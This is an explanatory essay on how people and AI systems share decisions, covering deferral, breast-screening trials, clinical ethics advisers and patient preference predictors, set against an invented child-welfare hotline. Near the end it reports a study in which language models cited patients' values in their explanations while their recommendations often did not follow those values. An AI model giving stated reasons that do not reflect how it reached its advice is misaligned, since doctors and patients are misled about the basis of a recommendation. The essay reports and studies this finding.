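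German trainee doctors describe something close to this careful kind of cooperation in *Artificial intelligence and clinical reasoning*, an interview study. They typically consider a diagnosis themselves, then use a language model to test it or suggest what they have missed. "I let myself be inspired, but I don't let myself be persuaded," one said. But interviews record what people aim to do, and these doctors may not manage it at the end of a long shift.

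*Doctors Stop Using ED AI As Shifts Progress* (Yesil, 2026) reports on a busy emergency department that tried a decision-support system called SHAKED for four weeks. The study followed 1,138 patients in two parallel units, only one of which had the system. Reviewers judged 99 of 100 sampled outputs clinically appropriate. Even so, use fell from 68 to 30 percent during the study, and patients stayed an average of 4.9 hours in both units.

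Each additional hour on shift reduced the odds that a doctor would open the system by 28 percent. A doctor with a 60 percent chance of opening it at the start of a shift would have a 29 percent chance after four hours and about a 10 percent chance after eight. Doctors were more likely to use the system when they were consulting radiology, so they seem to have saved it for cases where they expected it to help.

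Yesil attributes the decline within shifts to fatigue. That is plausible, but a doctor late in a shift may also have more patients waiting or fewer new ones to assess. The decline over the four weeks could be partly due to the novelty wearing off.

Clinicians sometimes use an algorithm more over time. *Safety of a large language model-based clinical decision support system* describes a tool that clinicians at 16 Kenyan clinics used in 47 percent of 78,366 consultations over three months. In July 2024, no clinic used it in more than 54 percent of consultations, but by September, seven used it in more than 60 percent.

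Fatigue could push people towards manual decisions in one workplace and towards automation in another, depending on which takes less effort. SHAKED's users had to open the system to get its advice, so it was easiest to decide without it. At a hotline where the flag appears automatically and sets the default decision, accepting the flag takes the least effort.

In at least one setting, working with a machine has taken less effort than working without one, with no apparent loss of quality. Sánchez describes a Swedish trial of breast screening with 105,934 women. Normally, two radiologists read every mammogram. With AI support, the reading workload fell by 44 percent, and radiologists found 6.4 cancers per 1,000 women instead of 5.0. Cancers found between screenings, which would suggest that the radiologists had missed something, were no more common. The saving was possible because the manual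 procedure already used two people, and the AI made the second one unnecessary for most mammograms. A hotline where one worker handles each call could not save effort this way.

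## Which arrangements make better use of human effort?

The Swedish screening trial saved effort by giving some mammograms more human attention than others. An agency can go further, letting the machine decide some cases alone and passing the rest to a person. Researchers call this deferral. For each case, the agency:

1. estimates the harm to expect if the machine decides
2. estimates the harm to expect if a person decides
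3. sends the case to the person only if the difference is worth the person's time

Suppose the hypothetical hotline sorts its referrals into three groups. A miss still counts as 5 and a needless investigation as 1. Of the 20 harmful cases the machine misses, six are in families with few records. The worker's figures are guesses that assume the worker weighs the machine's recommendation carefully.

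| Referrals | Number | Expected harm if the machine decides | Expected harm if a worker decides | Difference |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Flagged | 215 | 0.63 | 0.40 | 0.23 |
| Not flagged, few records | 85 | 0.35 | 0.15 | 0.20 |
| Not flagged, full records | 700 | 0.10 | 0.07 | 0.03 |

If the agency values the worker's extra time at 0.1 per referral, it should send the worker the first two groups, which make up 30 percent of referrals. Those take 43 minutes each and the others take 1, so the average is 13.6 minutes, compared with 30 for a manual decision. The total weighted harm is 235 if the machine decides everything, 169 with deferral and 148 with full cooperation, where a worker weighs every case. Deferral therefore achieves about three quarters of the reduction in harm that full cooperation would, in less than a third of the time.

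### Estimating who will do better

Raghu, Blumer and colleagues (2019), in *The Algorithmic Automation Problem*, tested dividing work between doctors and an algorithm on photographs of the retina, which doctors check for damage caused by diabetes. Doctors made errors on about 5.5 percent of the photographs and the algorithm on about 4 percent. The algorithm made no errors on about 40 percent of the photographs, but its error rate was far above its average on a small group. When the researchers divided the photographs between the algorithm and the doctors, the error rate fell to about 3.5 percent. Comparing only the averages would have favored automating the whole task and missed this improvement.

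Part of the gain came from moving human effort to harder cases. With fewer photographs to examine, several doctors could look at each one. The hotline could do something similar. Deferral would use 227 of its 500 staff hours, leaving another 55 minutes for each of the 300 referrals that reach a worker.

Raghu and colleagues calculated these results from grades that doctors had already given, so no doctor worked under the arrangement. Doctors who saw only difficult photographs all day might grade them more or less accurately than these doctors did.

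The simplest deferral rule hands a person every case in which the machine is unsure, even though the person may find those cases just as hard. *Mastering Multiple-Expert Routing* (2025) credits Madras and colleagues with introducing "learning to defer", which takes human decisions into account when training the machine. *Consistent Estimators for Learning to Defer to an Expert* (Mozannar and Sontag, 2020) proves that if all errors are equally bad, the best rule is to defer whenever the person is at least as likely as the machine to be right.

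Mozannar and Sontag also argue that a machine should learn to predict and to defer at the same time. Suppose workers are very good at judging families new to the agency, and the machine is too simple to model both new and known families well. If the machine is trained alone, its predictions will be a compromise between the two groups and may be poor for both. If it is trained together with its deferral rule, it can concentrate on known families and leave new ones to the workers. They tested their method largely with simulated experts. Later researchers have extended the approach to teams of experts, and *Consistent Learning-to-Defer with Expert-Conditional Advice* (2026) cites a method for controlling how the work is distributed.

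### What nobody looks for

The drawback of deferral is that nobody looks for unusual features in the other 70 percent of referrals. In an earlier example, a nurse reported that a man convicted of injuring a child had moved in with an unflagged family. If the agency had full records on that family, a deferral rule would close the referral without anyone considering the nurse's information.

Better training would not fully solve this problem. A machine can learn from past decisions that workers handle a certain kind of case well, even without access to what they heard. But a true broken leg does not appear in the records, so an estimate based on them can't identify the case that needs a person.

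The agency could check a random 5 percent of the automated referrals. This would take about 25 hours per 1,000 referrals and would find, on average, less than one of the 14 harmful cases among the 700. The checks would mainly help the agency notice changes in the machine's error rate.

People also correct machines in ordinary cases. *Does Algorithmic Uncertainty Sway Human Experts?* cites a study by Cheng and colleagues of Allegheny County's hotline, which compared the shares of black and white children whose referrals led to an investigation. The gap would have been 20 percent under the algorithm alone, but was 9 percent with workers deciding. Human discretion can also widen such gaps. In Kentucky, Albright found that judges were more likely to override a recommendation and set harsher bail conditions when the defendant was black. An agency considering whether to defer to an algorithm needs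 to know whether its own staff narrow or widen these gaps.

Studies of breast screening suggest how much work strict deferral might save and how many cancers it might miss. *AI performance by mammographic density in a retrospective cohort study* used past mammograms from 99,489 women in Norway, which an AI had scored from 1 to 10. If radiologists had skipped those with scores of 7 or below, they would have had 70.8 percent fewer mammograms to read, but 21 of the 688 cancers they had found at screening, or 3.1 percent, would have gone undetected. Yao and Chae (2026), in *Artificial Intelligence as a Triage Partner in Breast Cancer Screening*, describe a second Norwegian study in which the reduction would have been about 70 percent and 2.7 percent of the cancers found at screening would have been missed.

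### Keeping at least one radiologist

In the Swedish trial, called MASAI, AI scored each mammogram from 1 to 10, and radiologists still read all of them. One radiologist read those scored 1 to 9, and two read those scored 10, according to *Performance across different versions of an artificial intelligence model*. The AI also marked suspicious areas for the radiologists. The comparison group had the usual two readers and no AI.

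The table combines figures from *Screening performance and characteristics of breast cancer* (Hernström, Josefsson and colleagues, 2025) and Lund University's *AI support in breast cancer screening*.

| | With AI | Without AI |
|---|---|---|
| Women screened | 53,043 | 52,872 |
| Readings by radiologists | 61,248 | 109,692 |
| Women recalled for more tests | 1,110 | 1,027 |
| Cancers found at screening | 338 | 262 |
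| Interval cancers | 82 | 93 |

*Interval cancer, sensitivity, and specificity* (Gommers, Hernström and colleagues, 2026) reports the final results for the trial's main outcome, interval cancers, which are those found between screenings. There were 12 percent fewer with AI, but the true effect could be anything from a 35 percent reduction to an 18 percent increase. The trial therefore ruled out an increase of more than 20 percent, which was its aim. It didn't establish that AI reduces interval cancers, although Lund University announced the result as "Fewer missed cancer cases".

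Sensitivity rose from 73.8 to 80.5 percent, a difference unlikely to be due to chance. Sensitivity is the number of cancers found at screening divided by the total of those cancers and interval cancers, so most of the rise comes from the 76 extra cancers found at screening. Some cancers found at screening would never have harmed the patient, and finding more of those would also raise sensitivity. But 53 of the extra cancers were invasive, meaning they could spread, and AI support did not significantly increase false alarms.

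The trial can't show how much of the benefit came from sharing out the readings and how much from the marks on the images. AJMC (2026) notes that it covered one country and one round of screening, and that less experienced radiologists might get different results. Many Swedish regions have begun using AI this way. In November 2026, England launched a larger trial of AI-aided screening at 30 sites, according to The Citizen's *England launches world's largest AI-aided breast cancer screening trial* (2026).

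An AI can also direct extra effort to cases that people have already cleared. Hall (2026), in *Can AI Risk Prediction Optimize the Use of Supplemental MRI*, reports on a trial of women whose mammograms looked normal but whom an AI rated high-risk. The rate of "early detection failure" among those who had an additional MRI scan was less than a fifth of the rate among those who did not.

### A short list instead of one answer

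Other arrangements keep a person in every case but change what the machine contributes. One replaces the single recommendation with a short list, such as a conformal prediction set, from which the person must choose. The person no longer has to judge when to trust the machine, because it has already ruled out the options it rates as poor.

Straitouri, Tsirtsis and colleagues (2025), in *Narrowing Action Choices with AI Improves Human Sequential Decisions*, tested this with 1,600 people playing a game about a forest fire. At each turn, players chose one burning square of a map to put out. An AI rated every option, and players could choose only those rated close to the best one. The researchers varied how close an option had to be, from allowing only the AI's first choice to allowing any burning square.

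Players given a fairly narrow list did best, scoring about 30 percent better than players without help and 2.3 percent better than the AI alone. Few arrangements improve on a machine that is already much better than its users. But the researchers identified the best setting from the same games, so the 2.3 percent may be slightly too high, and results from a simple game may not carry over to a hospital.

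A short list helps little on a hotline, where the worker has only two options. A list with one option automates the decision, and a list with both leaves it entirely to the worker, so the arrangement becomes a form of deferral. A short list is more useful to a doctor choosing among 20 diagnoses, but a doctor who notices a rare sign of a disease that isn't on the list can't choose that disease. Allowing exceptions would fix this, but doctors would again have to judge when to overrule the machine.

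### Pointing to the facts that matter

A machine can also select facts for a worker to read without recommending a decision. *Algorithmic Feature Highlighting for Human–AI Decision-Making* (Guo and Spiess, 2026) describes an algorithm that picks out a few facts about each case for someone who doesn't have time to study every fact. The facts come directly from the records, so the worker can check them. The worker can also see which facts the machine has used, which should make it easier to avoid counting evidence twice.

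In a simulation by Guo and Spiess using data on about 1,500 homes around Minneapolis and St Paul, choosing up to ten facts to show separately for each home reduced the loss from bad estimates by more than half, compared with showing the same facts for every home. It also worked better than showing all 43 facts.

Leaving out a fact can help because even a usually informative fact may mislead in a particular case. For example, missed medical appointments may usually be a warning sign, but not if the clinic was closed for a month. However, an algorithm can leave out misleading facts only if it already has a good estimate of the right answer.

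The best selection of facts also depends on how people interpret it. A reader may take each fact at face value, or may ask why the algorithm chose it and draw conclusions from what is missing. Guo and Spiess show that a selection designed for readers who draw such conclusions can work extremely badly for those who don't, and recommend designing for readers who take the facts at face value. They modeled readers mathematically, so nobody yet knows whether real caseworkers would benefit.

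At the hotline, highlighting could shorten the 30 minutes a worker needs to form a view and draw attention to an unusual entry deep in a family's records. But the algorithm can't highlight what the caller has just said, and workers might stop reading anything it hasn't selected.

### Showing that a score is uncertain

A single score can look more definite than it is. Two equally accurate models may give the same person different scores because their developers made different small choices. Showing this uncertainty might stop people from relying on a number that could easily have been different.

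*Does Algorithmic Uncertainty Sway Human Experts?* measured how much such differences affect admissions at a selective American university. The researchers trained two models on slightly different sets of past applications. Admissions officers saw one model's score, from 1 to 10, for each of 19,545 new applicants, with the model chosen at random. The two models gave different scores to 73 percent of the applicants. Of those, 4.4 percent got in when officers saw the higher score and 4.0 percent when they saw the lower one.

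That difference could easily be due to chance. But so few applicants got in that the experiment can't rule out a meaningful effect. The margin of error includes an increase of about a quarter in an applicant's chance of admission.

The officers saw only one score and no sign that another model disagreed, so the experiment does not test whether showing uncertainty helps. It suggests that these officers did not much need a warning. They may have weighed the scores sensibly, or mostly ignored them, in which case the scores did little good either. Applicants with higher scores were more likely to get in, but this would probably have happened anyway, because the officers and the models used many of the same facts.

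Behzad and colleagues' experiment provides more direct evidence. Showing people the algorithm's confidence or accuracy on similar cases helped them on average but misled them when those figures were too high.

### Judging before seeing the advice

An agency can also require workers to record their own view before they see the machine's recommendation. This should stop the recommendation from influencing how they interpret the call. A worker who has already written "new partner, convicted of injuring a child" is less likely to overlook that fact when the machine doesn't flag the family.

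Buçinca, Malaya and Gajos tested this idea in *To Trust or to Think* (2021), along with two other ways of making people think before accepting an AI's suggestion. One made people wait for the suggestion, and the other showed it only if they asked. Taken together, the three designs made people less likely to accept wrong suggestions than they were when shown the suggestion with an explanation. But people tended to dislike the designs that worked best. The benefit was also greater for people who enjoy effortful thinking.

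In Schlicker and colleagues' heart-sound experiment, however, people who judged first did no better overall. Judging first may help someone who has good evidence of their own, but it can't supply evidence to someone who finds the task too hard, such as a doctor unsure what a heart sound means.

Verdicts recorded in advance also provide data for deferral, which requires an estimate of how often people are right without the machine. An agency could ask for these verdicts in a sample of cases, without adding the extra step to every call.

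### Learning where the machine goes wrong

People may also use a machine better once they have seen how its recommendations turn out. *Human learning is an understudied but promising lever for boosting human—AI synergy* (Berger, Burton and colleagues, 2026) re-examined the experiments that Vaccaro and colleagues had pooled from 74 papers. In a typical experiment, people judged about 30 cases in one session, without practising first or learning the right answers. Only ten of the papers included any feedback on outcomes.

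As in the original analysis, the table compares people who had a machine's help with whichever was better alone, in standard deviations.

| What people received | Average difference | Plausible range |
|---|---|---|
| No feedback | −0.17 | −0.37 to 0.00 |
| Feedback | +0.12 | −0.28 to +0.34 |
| Explanations without feedback | −0.31 | −0.48 to −0.11 |
| Explanations with feedback | +0.30 | −0.18 to +0.48 |

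Feedback may help people learn which of the machine's explanations come with right answers. But both ranges for the effect of feedback include zero, and none of the experiments randomly assigned some people to receive it. The experiments that gave feedback may have differed from the rest in other ways, such as using easier tasks.

People can also learn the wrong lesson from feedback, as physicians did in Vinas and colleagues' experiments. Berger and colleagues caution that people learn poorly from feedback that is late or unreliable, and hotline staff rarely learn what happened after they closed a referral. An agency might do better to train workers on old cases with well-established outcomes. Workers could learn about the machine's common mistakes this way, though the training would help little with a fact that turns up once in 10,000 calls.

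### Accuracy, effort and the unusual case

| Arrangement | Accuracy | Effort | Is the unusual case protected? |
|---|---|---|---|
| Strict deferral | Better than people or machine alone on retinal photographs | Much less than a manual decision | Only if it reaches a person |
| One reader for most cases, two for the riskiest | More cancers found in a large trial | 44 percent fewer readings | Yes, a person sees every case |
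| Short list | Slightly better than the AI in a game | Not measured | Only if the right option is on the list |
| Highlighted facts | Better in a simulation | Probably less reading | Only if the unusual fact is in the records |
| Showing uncertainty | Mixed results | Slightly more | Partly, by prompting a closer look |
| Judging first | Mixed results | More | Yes, if the person recognises what matters |
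| Feedback | Promising, but not tested directly | Extra time for training | Barely, because rare cases teach few lessons |

The Swedish arrangement has the strongest evidence and also protects the unusual case. A hotline with one worker per call can't copy it exactly, but it could vary how long that worker spends. The worker could listen to every caller for ten minutes and, for the 700 low-risk referrals, check whether the caller has mentioned anything important that the machine had no data on. Referrals where the caller had done so would get the full 43 minutes, like the 300 that the deferral rule selects. If there were 50 of these, the average would be about 22 minutes per referral, well below the 30 that a manual decision takes.

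Nobody appears to have tested this arrangement at a hotline. One obvious weakness is that workers may stop listening carefully, because only one in 50 of the low-risk calls involves serious harm.

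## What changes when the machine advises on the moral question itself?

The machines described so far estimate a fact or apply a threshold that people have set. Other systems recommend what someone ought to do. Suppose the invented hotline replaces its flag with a chatbot that reads the family's records and answers either "You should investigate" or "You should leave this family alone".

Each of the chatbot's answers combines an estimate of the risk with a view of how bad each mistake would be, and the worker sees neither. If the risk is 10 percent, advice to investigate makes sense only if a miss is at least nine times as bad as a needless visit, but the agency has set that ratio at five. A worker who is surprised by the advice can't tell whether the chatbot estimated a higher risk than they did or used a different ratio. A higher estimate might be a good reason to investigate, but a different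 ratio would not be, because the agency has already decided how bad each mistake is.

The worker can avoid this problem by asking for a probability and applying the agency's own threshold. That doesn't help with dilemmas that remain when everyone agrees on the facts, such as whether doctors should give a life-saving blood transfusion to an adult who refuses it on religious grounds.

### What would count as an error?

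If the machine flags a family and a thorough investigation finds that the children are safe, the flag was wrong. No later event shows in the same way that a moral recommendation was wrong. An "error" could mean that the machine disagreed with an ethics committee, that it misjudged what the patient wanted, or that its advice was morally wrong. Researchers can count disagreements with a committee, and they can count misjudged wishes if the patient can state them. Nobody can count morally wrong advice without first deciding which advice is right, and people disagree about that.

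Suppose a committee gives the morally right answer in 90 of 100 yes-or-no cases, and a machine agrees with the committee in 75 of them. The machine is right in only 65 cases if all 25 disagreements are in cases the committee got right, and in 85 if it is right in all ten cases the committee got wrong. Nobody can tell where in this range the machine falls without knowing which ten cases the committee got wrong. A machine that always agreed with the committee would be right in 90 cases and repeat all ten mistakes.

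An algorithm's agreement with a committee can still be useful. A doctor in a small hospital at night may have no committee to ask, and might reasonably want to know what one would probably say.

### An ethics adviser trained on 69 cases

Meier, Hein and colleagues built a system of this kind called METHAD, which advises on whether to give or continue a treatment (*Algorithms for Ethical Decision-Making in the Clinic*, 2022). They based it on Tom Beauchamp and James Childress's four principles, which are widely used in medical ethics: helping the patient, avoiding harm, respecting the patient's autonomy, and justice. METHAD leaves out justice because countries and philosophers disagree too much about how to share out medical resources.

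The user answers 20 questions about the case, such as how much the treatment might lengthen the patient's life, how likely that is, and whether the patient is capable of deciding. The answers go into a network of 21 nodes joined by 54 weighted connections. Each node stands for a concept an ethicist would recognise, such as "autonomy". A node adds up its weighted inputs, converts the total to a number between 0 and 1, and passes that number on. The process repeats until the numbers settle. The final output runs from 0, strongly against the treatment, to 1, strongly in favour.

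The researchers used a genetic algorithm to set the weights. It starts with random sets of weights, keeps those whose outputs come closest to the supplied answers, combines and slightly alters them, and repeats. The cases came from published collections, which often suggested a solution. When they didn't, the team's ethicists supplied the decision they thought a committee would probably reach. Meier and colleagues accept that even real committees' decisions "cannot be regarded as morally objective".

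METHAD's developers trained it on two thirds of the cases and tested it on the rest, using three different splits. Its advice matched the supplied answers in 92 percent of the training cases and 75 percent of the test cases.

| Type of case | Number of cases | Agreement in testing |
|---|---|---|
| Patient refuses treatment | 11 | 92% |
| Withholding or withdrawing treatment | 14 | 83% |
| Consent in minors | 11 | 81% |
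| Advance directives and consent in adults | 13 | 75% |
| Beginning of life, pregnancy and abortion | 8 | 68% |
| Futile treatment | 9 | 60% |
| Mental health | 3 | 27% |

Each test set contained about 23 cases, so 75 percent means agreement in roughly 17 of them. The figures for each type of case are even less certain, and the one for mental health comes from only three cases. Even if each of the 20 questions had just two possible answers, there would be more than a million combinations, but METHAD learned from fewer than 70 original cases and some altered copies of them.

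The percentages also depend on a cut-off at 0.5. An output of 0.45 counts as an error if the ethicists' answer was 0.6, while an output of 0.55 counts as agreement even if their answer was 1. A doctor would learn more from the output itself, since a number near 0.5 suggests a borderline case.

METHAD's most revealing failure involved competent patients who refuse a treatment that would help them greatly. The textbook example is a Jehovah's Witness who refuses a blood transfusion. METHAD scored treating such patients against their will between 0.3 and 0.6 too high. Many of its training cases paired a large benefit and few side effects with a recommendation to treat, and it had not learned that a patient's refusal can outweigh such a benefit. The researchers reduced the problem by adding variations of cases in which autonomy was decisive.

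They could recognise the mistake because most ethicists agree that a competent adult may refuse treatment. A doctor is most likely to want advice on questions that divide ethicists, such as some about abortion, where a similar mistake could easily go unnoticed.

The choice of moral framework matters too. *Using Algorithms to Make Ethical Judgements* (Coin and Dubljević, 2022) compares METHAD with a rival, the ADC model, which considers the agent's character, the deed and its consequences.

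Large language models can discuss far more kinds of dilemma than METHAD, but using them doesn't solve the problem of what to test the advice against. *Rare Diseases, Common Dilemmas* (2026) found that language models tended to put equal distribution of resources ahead of benefit to the patient, but it could not establish whether this preference was sound. It proposes having clinical ethicists and rare-disease specialists judge the same cases, which would again measure agreement with experts.

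### Predicting what a patient would have wanted

A patient's own wishes provide a clearer standard, at least when doctors can learn them. But many patients who need a decision about life support can't communicate. According to *Should Artificial Intelligence-Based Patient Preference Predictors Be Used for Incapacitated Patients?*, most people never write an advance directive, and the directives people do write often don't cover the situation that arises. Doctors usually turn to a relative, called a surrogate, who is supposed to choose what the patient would have chosen.

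Surrogates often misjudge what patients want. *The accuracy of surrogate decision makers* (2006) reviewed 16 studies in which patients said what treatment they would want in imaginary situations and surrogates tried to predict their answers. Across 2,595 patient-surrogate pairs, the surrogates were right 68 percent of the time. Surrogates chosen by the patient were no more accurate than next of kin, and discussing the patient's wishes beforehand didn't improve accuracy. *I Wish I Knew* cites evidence that such discussions only make surrogates less likely to say they don't know. Surrogates' own values may also influence their decisions, as *Personal Values Affect Decisions About Life-Sustaining Care for Older Patients* (Psychiatric News, 2026) reports in the case of people with dementia.

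*How Should Treatment Decisions Be Made for Incapacitated Patients, and Why?* (Shalowitz, Garrett-Mayer and Wendler, 2007) compared surrogates with a simple rule based on surveys of Americans. The rule predicts that patients want life-saving treatment if it gives them at least a 1 percent chance of being able to reason, remember and communicate, and that otherwise they don't. The rule was right in 78.5 percent of cases and surrogates in 78.4 percent. Both probably did well because these situations were easier to judge than those in the full review. Even so, a rule that used no information about the patient's personality or beliefs did as well as people who knew the patient.

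In 2014, Annette Rid and David Wendler proposed a more detailed version, the Patient Preference Predictor. *From inferring preferences to enabling choice* explains that the predictor would use large surveys to link treatment preferences to characteristics such as age, gender, education and religion. A hospital could then estimate what an incapacitated patient would probably want.

*Machine Learning-Based Patient Preference Prediction* (2025) tested the idea on survey data from 1,811 people in Switzerland. Three models predicted whether each person would want resuscitation if their heart and breathing stopped. One used only demographic data, another used the kind of data found in health records, and a third added information about personal preferences. All three were more accurate than the people's own partners, and the best reached 70.6 percent accuracy. The comparison with partners is more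 informative than a comparison with the 68 percent in the earlier review, which covered different people and questions.

As with the hotline's machine, a family needs to know how often a predictor makes each kind of mistake, not only its overall accuracy, because letting someone die who wanted to live is a different mistake from reviving someone who did not want to be revived.

In *The Enduring Promise of Personalising Patient Preference Prediction*, Earp, Porsdam Mann and colleagues (2026) defend a proposal to predict a patient's preferences with a language model trained on that person's own emails, health records or questionnaire answers. They acknowledge that the predictions would be hard to check against real decisions. Doctors can't ask an unconscious patient whether a prediction is right, and they will never find out if the patient dies. A patient who recovers may have been changed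 by the illness. Researchers therefore have to test predictors mainly on healthy or competent people who imagine being incapacitated.

A correct record of someone's wishes can go out of date. *Artificial intelligence and medical futility* cites a review in which about 30 percent of patients changed their preferences unpredictably. A predictor that perfectly reproduced what patients said last year could still be wrong about many of them now.

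How accurate a predictor must be depends on what the hospital would do without it. Biller-Andorno and colleagues argue that it should clearly outperform surrogates if doctors are going to use it to question their judgment or settle family disputes. Earp and colleagues reply that a predictor no better than a surrogate could still help patients who have no surrogate. These views are compatible, since a patient without relatives may otherwise have to rely on a doctor's guess. Shalowitz and colleagues cite several studies in which doctors predicted patients' wishes less accurately than surrogates did.

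More data may not be the best way to improve these systems. *Patient preference predictors revisited* (2025) describes a race to build ever more complex models on the assumption that they will be more accurate. Ballantyne and Style propose using a predictor to draft an advance directive while the person can still correct it, a suggestion Earp and colleagues welcome. This seems the most promising use, because the person can remove the machine's mistakes before anyone acts on them.

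Language models may also be poor at learning a person's moral preferences from examples. In *Who Gets the Kidney?* (2025), researchers gave language models 20 of a person's choices about which patient should receive a kidney. The examples brought little or no consistent improvement in the models' predictions of that person's other choices. A small neural network trained on the same 20 examples predicted those choices correctly 82 percent of the time, or 76 percent when people could also say they were undecided. The examples therefore contained enough information, but the language models did not use it well.

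### Is something lost by deferring on a moral question?

Even if a future version of METHAD agreed with ethicists 95 percent of the time, many philosophers who are happy to defer to experts about facts would hesitate to let it decide for them. Alison Hills gives the example of Eleanor, who wonders whether it is wrong to eat meat. Instead of thinking it through, she asks a trustworthy friend, who says it is, and she believes it.

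Hills accepts that Eleanor may now know that eating meat is wrong. But she doesn't understand why, so she can't explain it to anyone or work out what to think about a related question, such as wearing leather. When she stops eating meat, she does the right thing without responding to the reasons that make it right. Sarah McGrath also connects our discomfort with moral deference to the ideal of doing the right thing for the right reasons. She adds that choosing an adviser is a problem because we can check a weather forecaster against the weather but have no comparable way to check a moral expert.

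David Enoch defends moral deference with the example of someone who supports each war their country starts and concludes years later that it was unjust, while a friend sees this from the beginning. When the next war comes, Enoch argues, this person should defer to the friend, because otherwise they run a greater risk of supporting an unjust war, and other people will suffer for it. Someone who refuses to defer because they value their own moral understanding is putting a personal achievement ahead of the possible victims.

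The loss Hills describes is the same whether the adviser is a friend or a machine, but it matters more in some jobs than in others. A doctor who stops treatment has to explain the decision to a family, and "the computer recommended it" gives them nothing to examine or dispute.

A machine that gives reasons can reduce this loss. In an example that Earp and colleagues discuss, a predictor cites an old email in which the patient wrote about a friend's father who could not communicate after a stroke. The patient wrote that he would never want to be kept alive like that. A doctor can read the email and decide how much it matters instead of simply deferring to the machine.

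But a language model's stated reasons may not explain its answer. *The Value Sensitivity Gap* (2026) tested four models on two medical cases, varying the statement of what the patient valued. Every response mentioned those values, and nearly all cited them as an influence on the recommendation. Yet the advice moved in the direction the values implied only 62.5 percent of the time for Gemini 3 Pro and 75 percent for GPT-5.2 and Claude 4.5 Sonnet, compared with 100 percent for DeepSeek-R1. Two cases are very few, and newer models now exist, but a doctor should check whether the recommendation fits the patient's values, not only whether the explanation mentions them.

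McGrath's problem is harder to solve when the adviser is a machine. The person in Enoch's example has seen the friend proved right, at least in that person's own later judgment. A hospital could try something similar by recording the doctor's first view and the machine's advice, then asking a panel to review each case months later without knowing which was which. Suppose the panel agreed with the doctor in 80 of 100 cases and with the machine in 90. By the panel's standards, the doctor would wrong ten fewer patients by deferring to the machine.

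Enoch's argument is persuasive if there is evidence like this. The panel might share the machine's blind spots, but a doctor would need some reason to think so before ignoring the panel's findings. Meier and colleagues did not compare METHAD with practising doctors, so its 75 percent agreement gives a doctor no reason to defer to it.

### Is there a right to be judged as an individual?

Some critics would reject a prediction based on data about other people even if it were more accurate than a relative's. *P4s Are Either Unhelpful or Unnecessary* argues that treatment decisions should reflect the patient's own values, and that relying on correlations with race, age or social position threatens the patient's autonomy. Loomis made a similar claim about his sentence in Wisconsin. This objection is moral, so evidence that group rates help predict what individuals will do does not answer it.

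Shalowitz and colleagues imagine a 70-year-old Native American man with a PhD who has severe Alzheimer's disease and develops pneumonia. If 90 percent of highly educated Native American men over 50 would not want antibiotics in this situation, they argue, that is strong evidence that he wouldn't either. They point out that their method doesn't assume that everyone in a group wants the same thing. But if he belongs to the other 10 percent, relying on a survey of other men could deny him antibiotics he would have wanted, and he may die as a result.

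The usual reply is that all judgment relies on generalisation. Frederick Schauer argues in *Profiles, Probabilities, and Stereotypes* that even evidence that looks individual depends on it. For example, the man's daughter may remember him saying that he hated hospitals. To conclude that he would refuse antibiotics, she has to assume that people who say such things usually mean them, and still mean them when they are dying.

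Schauer's reply defeats the demand for a judgment that uses no generalisations, but not a more modest demand. Benjamin Eidelson argues that treating people as individuals requires giving reasonable weight to available evidence of how they have chosen to live. On this view, a doctor does the man no wrong by relying on the 90 percent figure when there is nothing else to go on, but does wrong him by relying on it without phoning his daughter.

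Respecting this right can take considerable time and effort, because someone has to make the call, read the letters or listen to the person at the other end of a hotline. A personalised predictor could search a patient's writings much faster than a doctor could, but Earp and colleagues report a warning from two critics, Starke and Jox, that it might default to the views most common in its original training data. The doctor would then be using group statistics while believing that the advice was about this patient. Earp and colleagues consider this a technical problem that developers can fix, and agree that it needs testing.

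### What should doctors keep for themselves?

Andrew Parsons and Adam Rodman, physicians at the University of Virginia and Harvard, argued in October 2026 that doctors must remain accountable for treatment decisions however good AI becomes at diagnosis. *The Crucial Responsibilities Doctors Must Never Offshore to AI* (UVA Research News, 2026) summarises their commentary. Parsons and Rodman accept that AI can already match or exceed doctors at some tasks, including diagnosis from written cases. But choosing a treatment means deciding which risks a particular patient should accept, and they think that question has no simply correct answer.

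Clinical trials and guidelines may not fit a patient who has several illnesses, lives in difficult circumstances or wants something other than what the trial measured. "Deviating from the technically correct answer is often good medicine," they write, and someone must take responsibility for doing so. They add that this responsibility is real only if the doctor still reasons about the decision and has a stake in the outcome. A doctor who signs whatever the machine recommends would not meet their standard.

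Their claim about having a stake is less convincing as an argument that it leads to better decisions. As they say, people who will have to answer for a result probably do weigh their options differently from a system with nothing to lose, but the difference can be harmful. The experiments with mock jurors suggest that doctors have a legal reason to follow a machine's advice even when they think it is wrong for the patient.

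The case for accountability is stronger as a claim about what doctors owe their patients. A patient whose treatment has gone badly can reasonably expect a person to explain the choice, admit any mistake and help put it right. This is true even if the machine's advice was better on average than the doctor's judgment.

### Why people object to moral machines but follow their advice

Bigman and Gray found in 2018 that people tend to dislike machines making moral decisions in medicine, law, driving and the military, even when the decisions turn out well. Participants objected partly because they thought machines could not fully think or feel.

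Dietvorst and Bartels (2021) asked 700 people to imagine that their health insurer planned to use an algorithm for certain decisions. Chicago Booth, the business school where both researchers worked, reports that the more morally relevant people found those decisions, the more inclined they were to switch insurers. People expected an algorithm to pursue the best outcome and ignore values such as fairness and honesty. They also disliked human decision-makers who weighed only costs and benefits, but still preferred them to algorithms.

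Yet people who receive moral advice from a machine often follow it. Krügel, Ostermaier and Uhl (2022), in *Zombies in the Loop?*, ran three online experiments with 1,593 Americans, excluding those who failed a comprehension question. Each participant took the role of a recruiter filling a job, a prosecutor deciding which of two suspicious firms to raid, or an official with one place on a kidney waiting list, and had to choose between a friend and a stranger. An adviser told them that favouring the friend was either acceptable or unacceptable.

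Participants gave their answers on a scale from 0 to 100. The table shows how many leaned towards the friend.

| Adviser | Told that favouring the friend was acceptable | Told that it was unacceptable |
|---|---|---|
| Impartial person | 43% | 23% |
| Algorithm based on impartial people's judgments | 34% | 20% |
| Algorithm with an unknown basis | 32% | 21% |
| Convicted criminal | 27% | 28% |
| Algorithm based on convicted criminals' judgments | 36% | 15% |

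Participants ignored the criminal's advice, but the algorithm that imitated criminals influenced them about as much as the impartial person did. It is hard to see how both reactions could be reasonable. The evidence that the algorithm with an unknown basis influenced participants is a little weaker. Its effect was clear on the full scale, but chance could just about explain it in the yes-or-no figures above, and the effect was small in the kidney scenario.

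Participants also did not notice how much the advice affected them. About three quarters said they would have made the same judgment without it, but more than half thought most other participants would have judged differently. Krügel and colleagues suggest people may accept such advice because it relieves them of an uncomfortable choice. The participants spent about five minutes on an imaginary problem, so a judge or doctor with a real case might think harder.

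The same researchers later showed participants real ChatGPT answers to dilemmas about sacrificing one person to save five. ChatGPT had produced arguments for the sacrifice on some occasions and against it on others. Participants' judgments moved towards whichever answer they had read, even when they knew it came from a chatbot.

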